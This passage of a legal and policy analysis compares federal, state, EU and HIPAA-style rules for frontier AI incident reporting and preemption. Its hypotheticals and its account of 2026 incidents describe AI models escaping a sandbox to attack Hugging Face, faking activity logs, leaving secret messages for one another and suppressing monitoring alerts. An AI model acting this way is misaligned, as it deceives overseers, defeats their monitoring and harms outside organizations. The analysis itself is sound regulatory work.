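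Penalties are harder to rank. If a developer filed one incident report ten days late, the maximum federal penalty would be $10 million, while New York's would be $1 million for a first violation. The Future of Privacy Forum, assessing the similar penalty in the June draft, thought the state laws might be harsher because they do not clearly cap penalties for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. That could matter if a state counted many violations on a single day.

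### A theft of model weights, hour by hour

Suppose the FRONTIER Act's duties are in force without preemption, so all four laws apply in full. A large, privately held developer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has probably copied its model weights. The intruder took no customer data, and nobody has been hurt. The developer also sells its model in Europe and has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

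A week later, the developer learns that criminals used the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers. A patient has been injured, and others are still in danger.

| Time since discovery | Notice due | Would the July ceiling remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 72 (Thursday) | Incident report to the Under Secretary | No |
| Hour 120 (Saturday) | Incident report to the EU's AI Office | No |
| Hour 168 (second Monday) | None yet, but news of the injury starts the state deadlines | – |
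| Hour 192 (Tuesday) | Emergency notice to law enforcement; one notice to the right agency can satisfy all four laws | No, because the federal duty remains |
| Hour 240 (Thursday) | Incident report to New York's AI office | Yes |
| Hour 240 (Thursday) | Incident report to Illinois's emergency management agency | Yes |
| Hour 240 (Thursday) | Incident report to Illinois's attorney general | Yes |
| Hour 528 (day 22) | Incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes |

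The developer must give seven notices and update its earlier federal and EU reports. A ceiling would remove four of the seven, if "new" obligations in section 9 means additional ones. States that opted in would still receive the federal report.

During the first week, however, the developer would not have to file an incident report with any state, because none of the three laws requires a company to report the theft of model weights, even those of its most powerful model, unless someone is hurt. If the criminals never used the model, a ceiling would remove no state reporting duty, but the federal bill would add one because it covers every theft. So for weight theft, the FRONTIER Act's own reporting duty is a bigger change for developers than the state duties it would displace.

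A deceptive model would produce more duplication. Suppose a model falsifies its activity logs so that it can keep working on a task its developer has forbidden, and does so in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. None of the four laws requires an injury. The developer would owe reports to the Under Secretary, New York and both Illinois offices within 72 hours, and to California within 15 days. A ceiling would again remove four reports, this time all from the same incident.

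Large developers must also file regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The usual schedule under all four laws is every three months, or 16 filings a year in total. A ceiling would remove 12 of them. It might not remove the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require, because these do not describe catastrophic risk. But a developer could argue that they are a form of registration for managing that risk, which section 9 bars.

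### Duplicate paperwork, separate judgments and contradictions

Sending the same information to several offices is the cheapest part of complying with different laws. California and New York require the same four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Illinois and the federal bill require nearly the same. A developer could write one report by the earliest deadline and send it to every office.

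The state laws also let developers use documents they already produce. California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks before it required them to. In all three states, a developer can include its model report in a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model. All three can also let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, a form of substituted compliance, though New York would still require a copy of each federal report.

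Different definitions are more expensive, because lawyers and engineers have to decide separately whether each law applies. In the hospital example, a lawyer would have to decide whether the theft "resulted in" the patient's injury, since criminals attacked the hospital a week later. The federal bill avoids that question by covering every theft.

The definitions of catastrophic risk also differ. The state laws cover, among other things, a model that gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The federal bill adds cyber weapons and replaces the expert-level test with assistance "that is not publicly available". A model that reveals an obscure, unpublished laboratory shortcut might meet only the federal test, while one that gives expert-level guidance by combining public sources might meet only the state test. The developer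 would have to test and describe its models against both definitions.

Such differences can exist even within one state. California's SB 53 requires developers to report theft of model weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, but its whistleblower provisions also count theft that causes property damage.

Law firms disagree about how much the state laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and thinks that together they set a national standard in practice. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert written before Illinois acted, describes the New York law as "another unique state standard" and points to its 72-hour deadline. For incident reporting, Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits better, because the three legislatures used nearly identical definitions and set compatible deadlines.

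New York could still diverge from the other states without passing another law, because its new office may write rules that require further reports, including more information after an incident. A developer cannot plan for those rules by reading the statute, so supporters of a ceiling have a stronger case about future differences than about present ones.

On their face, none of the three state laws today requires what another prohibits, and the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties would not create such a contradiction. All four laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

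The laws come closest to contradicting each other over secret government work. An intelligence agency might buy a new frontier model under a contract that forbids the developer to reveal that the model exists. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer delay the public model report and send it to the Under Secretary instead. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The RAISE Act has no such exception, so New York could require a public report before or at delivery, although the developer could redact almost all of it.

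Even a heavily redacted report might reveal that the model exists. A court might hold that federal law displaced New York's duty, but the developer would have to decide what to publish before the court ruled. Congress or New York could fix this problem with a one-sentence exception, without a ceiling on every other reporting duty.

### What the cost figures show

None of the three state laws includes an estimate of what developers will spend on compliance, and no covered company appears to have published its own costs. The most prominent number, from the trade group CCIA, measures something other than these compliance costs.

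In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. CCIA assumed that without state rules, businesses would adopt AI sooner and become more productive, and that the resulting income would produce more tax. It chose the assumptions about adoption and productivity itself, so the estimate is not independent.

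Even if those assumptions are right, they have little bearing on frontier reporting. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and at most two of them, California's and New York's, were frontier reporting laws. A bank deciding whether to use AI for loan applications might worry about a state law on automated decisions, but it has much less reason to care whether OpenAI sends an incident report to one government office or four.

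The state laws do not make a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model. Developers can publish a model report on release day, they report incidents after they happen, and Illinois's audits are yearly. This weakens the reply CCIA could make, that reporting duties slow the release of new models and so delay adoption everywhere. The FRONTIER Act would also leave most other state AI laws in force, including rules on how businesses use AI. Its ceiling could therefore deliver only a small part of the $600 billion, even if CCIA's estimate for all state laws is correct.

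A rough calculation helps in judging the reporting duties themselves. Suppose, using invented figures, that adapting each quarterly risk summary for another state takes 20 hours at $500 an hour, and that the independent audit Illinois requires costs $1 million. Twelve state summaries a year would cost $120,000, bringing the annual total to $1.12 million. That is about 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that only just meets the states' $500 million threshold.

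Suppose all 50 states pass such laws and each requires its own audit. The summaries would still cost only $2 million a year, but the audits would cost $50 million, a tenth of that developer's revenue. These costs would matter to a developer near the threshold but hardly to a company as large as Google.

One audit could satisfy several states if they agreed on its scope, but they might not. Illinois requires an auditor to check compliance with the state's own framework and transparency rules, while the yearly federal audit would check whether a developer followed the framework it wrote. The two audits would use much of the same evidence, but neither report would fully replace the other.

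A company can send another copy of an incident report at little cost, while a separate audit takes months of work by outsiders who need access to its records and staff. The cost argument therefore supports a ceiling on audits, or at least a common audit standard, more strongly than a ceiling on incident reports.

### The precedent of data breach notices

Companies already deal with a different law in every state when hackers steal personal data. California's breach notification law, the first in the country, took effect in 2003, and Alabama became the last state to pass one in 2018. Which law applies generally depends on where the affected people live, so a single break-in at a national retailer can trigger all 50 state laws.

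State data breach notification laws differ more than the frontier AI laws do. States disagree about which kinds of data are covered, whether a company must notify customers if harm is unlikely, and when it must notify the attorney general. Some set a fixed number of days for notifying customers, while others require notice without unreasonable delay. Congress has considered a single national standard many times but has never enacted a general one.

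Large companies commonly manage this by making charts of the state rules and working to the shortest deadline. Businesses far smaller than any large frontier developer have to comply too. Their experience is good evidence that national companies can operate under 50 reporting laws, so it is hard to argue that three similar laws are unworkable.

State data breach laws do not show that differing state rules are cheap or sensible. Companies hire specialist lawyers to work out whom they must notify, and some of that money would be better spent on security. Breach laws also mostly concern facts that a lawyer can check, such as whether a stolen file contained Social Security numbers. Whether a developer has lost control of a model is a technical judgment on which experts may disagree, so 50 different definitions of loss of control would cause more trouble than 50 different deadlines.

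The comparison also shows that states could most usefully avoid differences in definitions, which force a developer's engineers to answer a new question for each state while they are still investigating the incident. Differences in recipients are easier to handle, because developers can add names to a mailing list.

### Reports that developers already owe in Europe

Even under a federal ceiling, most frontier developers would face more than one set of rules, because they also sell in the European Union. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models there. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer large enough to be covered by the American laws will therefore normally face the EU's heavier duties too if it offers its frontier model in Europe.

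Those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, securing the model, and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice offers one way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each covered model, and report incidents by fixed deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

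The five-day deadline in the weight-theft example comes from this code. A developer that has signed it would have to tell European officials about a serious theft of weights even if nobody had been hurt, while American state officials might not be told.

To meet their European duties, developers already need staff who can investigate an incident, describe it to a government and protect the sensitive details. Much of that work can also be used for reporting to an American state, especially since the state laws require developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. This overlap weakens the argument that state reporting would force developers to build an expensive new system.

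Each new American definition of an incident adds to an existing set. A developer operating under the EU, federal and three state laws could have to apply five legal tests to one incident, even if one investigation supplied all the facts. Congress could reduce that burden, under either a floor or a ceiling, by using definitions close to the states' or the EU's.

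## Whether states make up for federal inaction

State reporting rules are worth the burden only if they provide something that the federal government does not. The federal government may impose no reporting duty, fail to enforce one, or keep one that no longer fits the technology. California, New York and Illinois passed reporting laws while Congress passed none. But when AI models broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, California officials concluded that the state's new law did not require a report. The state's attorney general got more information from the developer by using much older laws.

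### A federal duty that lasted less than fifteen months

The federal government once required frontier developers to report. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would include training planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the rule never took effect.

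SB 53 came into force more than eleven months after Biden's order was revoked. It requires incident reports, which the order did not, but neither SB 53 nor the New York and Illinois laws require developers to tell officials about a training run in advance, as the order did.

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Any federal reporting law would therefore remove one risk that state laws now guard against, though a later administration could still neglect to enforce it.

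The federal arrangements of 2026 are mostly voluntary. Under the June program, according to Bullock, the National Security Agency evaluates models before release for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. On September 29, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The companies committed to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Trump had the executives promise to "self-police". Because the accord is not binding, no agency can penalize a company for ignoring it.

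Federal officials have sometimes acted forcefully without help from any state. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI after one of the summer's incidents, though "to little avail", as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Officials can intervene in these ways only if they already know that something is wrong, and a reporting duty is meant to give them that knowledge.

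### California's first year under SB 53

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports that SB 53 requires. Its online portal accepts incident reports from developers and the public, as well as summaries of the catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office has not disclosed how many reports it has received.

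Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked about this at a hearing on August 10. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director for homeland security, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents but gave no number, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

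The public cannot use records requests to find out how many incident reports developers have filed. CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect that these reports are closed to public-records requests. The legislature and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires Cal OES to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

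Cal OES must publish its first anonymized summary of incidents by January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must begin publishing anonymized reports on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to the National Law Review. Because the law covers so few large developers, Cal OES may have to omit many details to keep them anonymous.

California does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53 by the start of December. The law's most visible result is the safety frameworks that developers publish, though xAI's brief plan shows how little a framework has to contain.

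Cal OES was still preparing for the work seven months after the law took effect. Snow told the hearing that his staff were writing standard procedures for extreme AI incidents and had briefed developers on their SB 53 obligations after the summer's incidents. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, still treated basic choices as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

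States also compete for staff with the companies they oversee. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Cal OES, but another went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, went to OpenAI. In November 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). California does not appear to have published a budget for its SB 53 work, while the June draft of the federal bill would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

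New York has no record to judge yet because developers do not have to comply until January. Its new office will have funding from developers' fees and the power to make rules. But Bullock expects practical and constitutional limits to prevent a state financial regulator from supervising California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

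In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. Snow told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He added that the public learned of it, and of similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, because the companies chose to disclose them.

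The main reason is that SB 53 makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured.

The exclusion in California's AI law covers deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the statute expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Mission Local reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the models left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring.

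It is harder to say whether the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the Hugging Face attack did far less harm than that. But the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways such harm could happen. California could have argued that an escape followed by an autonomous attack was evidence of that risk. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so the state may have judged the incident without knowing about the faked logs. In September, Cal OES still defended a narrow reading, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

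The table compares four incidents with SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which covers loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

| Incident | How it became public | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, in July | No, according to the state; the deception branch is arguable | Very likely, as loss of control |
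| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems | Anthropic, after searching its test logs | Probably not; nobody was hurt, and no deception of Anthropic is known | Uncertain, because an outside evaluator had left internet access open |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | Reuters, in September | No, unless the agents deceived OpenAI | Probably, as loss of control |
| OpenAI's internally deployed agents suppress monitoring alerts | OpenAI, in October | Yes, if this showed materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, on the same condition, and perhaps as loss of control |

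The October disclosure is a better test of SB 53 than the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was using those agents in its own work rather than evaluating them. Bonta cites the disclosure in a lawsuit against the company, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also reported it to Cal OES.

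The deception branch is also weak in practice because the developer decides first whether its model's behavior showed materially greater catastrophic risk. If it decides the behavior did not, it files nothing, and the state may never learn the facts it would need to disagree.

Computing thresholds can also leave incidents out. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that a model below the frontier threshold had been involved in her company's incidents. She suggested that California consider whether its training threshold was too high.

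More state laws of the same kind would not have helped. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so even if their laws had been in force in July, the Hugging Face attack would have raised the same doubts in all three states. This weakens the argument that several governments are unlikely to miss the same problem, because states that copy one another's statutes are more likely to have the same gaps. Copying does, however, keep compliance costs low. In this incident, the federal bill would have done more than all three state laws together, whether it set a floor or a ceiling.

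### What voluntary disclosure left out

OpenAI did tell the public a great deal about the Hugging Face attack. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the company's promised account would probably help the state more than a report under SB 53, which need only contain a "short and plain statement" of what happened. OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the attack.

But OpenAI set the terms of the researchers' study. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behavior in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated the problem. The public learned of the German website from a news report, not from OpenAI. Voluntary disclosure thus produced a detailed account of one incident but left out others.

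California had chosen a narrow reporting duty. Late changes to SB 53 in September 2025 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in defending his bill, but SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have given the state another source of information.

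In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Snow told the August hearing that Cal OES was reviewing the law's thresholds. By the start of October, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents, CBS News reported.

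### A lawsuit under older state law

Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, and sued on November 16. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The state also claims OpenAI created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community. News reports of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53.

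The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. These admitted losses of control are not confirmed attacks on outsiders. Still, the figure is the strongest evidence so far that a state can make up for federal inaction, although it came from an investigation rather than the state's reporting law.

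However, the investigation began only after the attack became public, and the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has shared information constructively. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims.

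The penalties under the older law are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. Under SB 53, failing to report one incident can cost a large developer up to $1 million, but only if the law covers the incident.

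A state can sue an AI developer without having a frontier AI law. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without outside oversight, Tom's Hardware reports. At least eight states had sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users before California filed its suit, according to the Associated Press.

The FRONTIER Act's ceiling would leave most of this power in place, because section 9 does not affect generally applicable law. Disputes might still arise over remedies. If a Florida court ordered OpenAI to accept an outside auditor, the company could argue that the order was an auditing requirement, which section 9 bars. Florida would answer that the order enforced a general law. Congress could settle the point by stating that section 9 does not limit what courts may order under such laws.

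### Federal pressure on state lawmakers

States can make up for federal inaction only if they are willing to legislate, and federal officials, including some Democrats, have discouraged them. In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling the risks it addressed "hypothetical", and he did. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna said federal regulation would be better, but Congress has still not passed any.

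In Utah, the Trump administration intervened against a frontier AI bill, HB 286, after it had cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state Senate majority leader a letter opposing the bill, which then died in the Senate, Broadband Breakfast reports. The letter had no legal force, but Utah's Republican leaders had political reasons not to defy a Republican president. Other concerns may also have counted against the bill.

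Colorado had passed an AI Act that regulated the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14 that relies mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast. No court had ruled by then, so the episode doesn't show whether the original law was valid. It is also weak evidence about frontier reporting laws, which require less of companies and apply to far fewer of them.

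Federal agencies have also tried to displace state laws by interpretation. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. A policy statement tells companies how an agency reads the law, but courts decide whether that reading is right. The commission's theory is that state laws yield where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. This would be hard to apply to frontier reporting today because there is no federal reporting scheme for a state deadline to conflict with. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general had opposed a similar move by the Federal Communications Commission in December 2025, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

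Federal pressure has not stopped every state. Illinois enacted its frontier law in 2026, after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and California and New York kept theirs. A federal floor would help states defend such laws in court, because Congress would have expressly allowed stricter rules. But the White House could still lobby state legislatures, as it did in Utah.

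### Which kinds of inaction a floor would cure

While Congress passes nothing, states are free to create any reporting duty they choose. The choice between a floor and a ceiling matters only once a federal law exists, and it matters most for subjects that law leaves out. For example, a floor would let a state revive the requirement in Biden's order for advance notice of large training runs, but the July ceiling would not if the aim was to monitor catastrophic risk. No state has revived it in nearly two years, though, so that freedom has had no practical value yet.

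If the federal office received reports but did nothing with them, a ceiling that let states enforce the federal duty would achieve much of what a floor would. Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been in force in July, California had opted in, and OpenAI had hidden its part in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face could have told the state about the intrusion. If investigators had traced it to OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta could have sued for up to $1 million for each day the report was late, or up to $30 million for a 30-day delay. He could have brought the same suit under a floor if Congress had kept that enforcement power. SB 53 would have added little because its loss-of-control duty did not cover the attack.

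States enforcing a federal duty would still depend on federal officials, who could delay the opt-in or pause state suits. The Under Secretary could also define "loss of control" narrowly in rules, and a state would have to enforce the duty under that definition unless a court rejected the rules. Under a floor, California could enforce its own definition in its own courts. Congress could give states some of the same protection under a ceiling by letting their suits continue if the federal government had not acted within a fixed period.

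A floor makes the most difference when a federal duty has gone out of date. That can happen quickly: SB 53's definition of an incident proved too narrow for the Hugging Face attack less than seven months after the law took effect. California can amend its definition without waiting for other states. If a federal definition proved equally narrow, the July ceiling would prevent California from requiring the missing reports, and the Under Secretary could fill the gap only as far as the statute allowed.

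A floor does not ensure that states will notice when a duty has become outdated or have the staff to revise it well. It also cannot replace federal work that states are unable to do. If the National Security Agency stopped testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, California could require developers to report their own test results or hire an outside evaluator. But it could not order the agency to resume testing, and it could not obtain the classified intelligence the agency's analysts use.

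## HIPAA as a federal floor

HIPAA's privacy rules bind most doctors, hospitals and health insurers, but let states protect patients' privacy more strictly. Companies and courts have worked with this floor for more than two decades, so it offers evidence of how a floor works in practice. That evidence may not fully apply to AI reporting, because HIPAA mainly restricts disclosure, while an AI reporting law would require it.

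### How health privacy got a floor

The *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996* (HIPAA) dealt mainly with insurance coverage and electronic billing. Section 264 gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) one year from enactment to recommend privacy standards to Congress, and gave Congress three years from enactment to pass a privacy law. If Congress missed that deadline, HHS had to write the rules itself within another six months. Those rules could not override any state law that was "more stringent". Congress therefore made the fallback rules a floor before anyone knew what they would contain.

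HHS wanted Congress to make the privacy law a floor too. In its 1997 recommendations, *Confidentiality of Individually Identifiable Health Information*, it acknowledged that a single national standard might be easier to administer and might serve some privacy interests better. But it proposed "floor preemption" because many states had written laws on HIV and mental health records after wide public debate, and federal officials could learn from their experience. It advised Congress to reconsider if two sets of rules impaired health care, led to mistakes that exposed patients' records, or left patients unsure of their rights.

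The affected groups split much as they have over AI. The American Health Information Management Association, which represents people who manage medical records, wanted one strict national standard in place of state laws (*AHIMA blasts Congress' failure to pass privacy bill*). Providers working in several states warned that a patchwork of rules would "spell disaster" (Relias Media, *Congress races to meet privacy law deadline*). But Koyanagi (1999) told Congress that a coalition of patient and consumer groups firmly agreed on a floor. State insurance regulators also favored a federal minimum, though their national association, NAIC (1999), asked Congress to give states a way to measure their laws against it.

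*Medical Records Confidentiality*, a briefing for Congress (Redhead, Relyea and Stevens 2000), counted seven comprehensive bills and called their treatment of state law "hotly debated". One Senate bill, S. 578, would have kept state laws that were at least as protective as the federal one if states enacted them before the federal law took effect, and preempted most later ones. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would have a similar effect if "new" obligations means later ones, but S. 578 avoided that ambiguity by tying the cutoff to a date. A House bill, H.R. 1941, would have let people ask HHS whether a state law was more protective. Anyone who relied on the answer would generally have been safe from penalties, unless a court had decided otherwise.

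None of the bills passed by the August 21, 1999, deadline. *Serious differences stall movement on privacy bill*, a trade press report from that summer, attributed the delay to disputes over preemption, patients' right to sue, police access to records and parents' access to their children's records. The fallback may also have made a compromise less likely, since anyone who preferred a floor could get one by waiting.

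HHS proposed its rule that November and received more than 50,000 comments. It published the final version, *Standards for Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information*, on December 28, 2000, ten months late. Most organizations had to comply by April 14, 2003, according to HHS's *Privacy Standards*, and small health plans had another year. State privacy laws stayed in force for the nearly seven years between the statute's enactment and the April 2003 deadline. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would instead apply from enactment, before developers had a federal channel for incident reports.

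### How the rule compares federal and state law

The regulations compare individual provisions, so one part of a state statute can survive while another falls. The current text, in the eCFR's *Preemption of State Law*, the government's online edition of its regulations, works in three steps:

1. Is the state provision "contrary" to the federal one? It is if an organization would find it impossible to comply with both, or if the state provision is an obstacle to the federal law's full purposes. If it is not contrary, both apply.
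2. If it is contrary, does it concern the privacy of identifiable health information, and is it more stringent? If so, the state provision prevails.
3. If it is contrary and not more stringent, does another exception save it? If none does, federal law displaces it.

A state provision is more stringent if it meets any one of six criteria.

| Subject of the state provision | What makes it more stringent |
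|---|---|
| Use and disclosure of records | It restricts a use or disclosure that the federal rule permits, unless the disclosure is to the patient or to HHS for enforcement |
| Access and corrections | It gives patients greater rights to see or amend their records |
| Information for patients | It gives them more information about uses, disclosures, rights and remedies |
| Patients' permission | It narrows what a permission covers or how long it lasts, adds privacy protection, or reduces pressure on the patient to agree |
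| Record-keeping and lists of past disclosures | It requires more detail or a longer period |
| Any other matter | It gives the patient greater privacy protection |

Under three of the criteria, a state law counts as more stringent if it requires more disclosure, because patients benefit from seeing their own records and learning who else has seen them. The regulation favors secrecy elsewhere, but the two are consistent because both are meant to serve the patient's interests.

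HHS can also grant an exception for a state provision that fails the stringency test if the provision is necessary to prevent health care fraud, to regulate insurance, to collect reports on the delivery or cost of care, or to meet a compelling need in public health, safety or welfare. If a provision meant to meet a compelling need conflicts with the privacy standards, HHS must also find that the intrusion on privacy is warranted. State laws whose main purpose is to control drugs such as opioids can also qualify for an exception.

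A state seeking an exception from HIPAA preemption must apply through its governor or another chief elected official, and the federal rule applies until HHS decides. An exception covers everyone subject to the state provision, according to HHS's *Will a State law preemption exception determination apply only to the entity*. It lasts until HHS revokes it or a material change in the state or federal law removes the reason for it.

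The 1996 Act itself protects two groups of state laws, so they need neither an exception nor a finding that they are stricter. The first group requires reports of disease, injury, child abuse, births and deaths, or supports public health investigations. The second requires health plans to give states information for audits, program monitoring and licensing.

Like AI reporting laws, these laws make private organizations tell a government what they know, so they are a closer comparison than privacy laws. For example, HIPAA does not stop a state from requiring a doctor who diagnoses measles to report the patient's name. Congress could take the same approach to AI by exempting state incident-reporting laws from preemption as a class, so that courts would not have to decide whether each one was stricter than the federal law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act instead bars states from regulating incident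 reporting.

### Who decides whether a state law is stricter

HHS decides requests for exceptions to preemption but refuses to decide whether a state law is more stringent than HIPAA. It considers such a ruling "neither necessary nor appropriate" because the regulations already exempt more stringent laws from preemption. Each hospital or insurer has to compare the laws itself, and if it gets the comparison wrong, it may break one law by following the other.

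When HHS first proposed the rule, some commenters objected that the test for "contrary" laws would be time-consuming and confusing for states, which would have to examine all their health privacy laws (reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*). In March 2001, a trade group for supermarkets, many of which run pharmacies, pointed out that the process for requesting exceptions did not cover stringency questions (FMI 2001). The group wanted a uniform national standard. Doctors in South Carolina argued that the words "more stringent" were unconstitutionally vague, but a federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2003.

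H.R. 1941's advisory opinions would have addressed much of this criticism. They would also have given HHS more influence over state law, since few hospitals would follow a state rule after the department had told them it was weaker than the federal one.

### Florida's nursing home records

A dispute over nursing home records in Florida shows what can happen when two governments read the same laws differently. Since 1987, Florida had required nursing homes to give a former resident's medical records, on request, to the resident's spouse, guardian or certain others. HIPAA protects the records of people who have died, but it lets a "personal representative", such as the executor of the estate, see them.

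Several nursing home companies refused requests for residents' medical records from spouses and from people who had held a resident's power of attorney, because the companies did not think the requesters were personal representatives. The requesters complained to HHS, which sided with the companies. Florida's health care agency then cited the companies for breaking state law. The companies could not satisfy both governments, so they asked a federal court to declare the Florida law preempted.

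Florida argued that its law fit within HIPAA because, under the federal rule, state law determines who may act for a dead patient. On April 9, 2013, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the nursing homes in *OPIS Management Resources LLC v. Secretary Florida Agency for Health Care Administration*. Writing for the court, Black (2013) found that the Florida law let a spouse have the resident's records for any reason, without authorizing the spouse to act *on behalf of* the resident. The law therefore obstructed HIPAA's aim of keeping health information confidential, so federal law displaced it.

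A recent amendment to the federal rules did not help Florida either. It let providers share a dead patient's information with relatives who had been involved in the patient's care or had paid for it, but only information relevant to that involvement, and Florida's law had no such limit.

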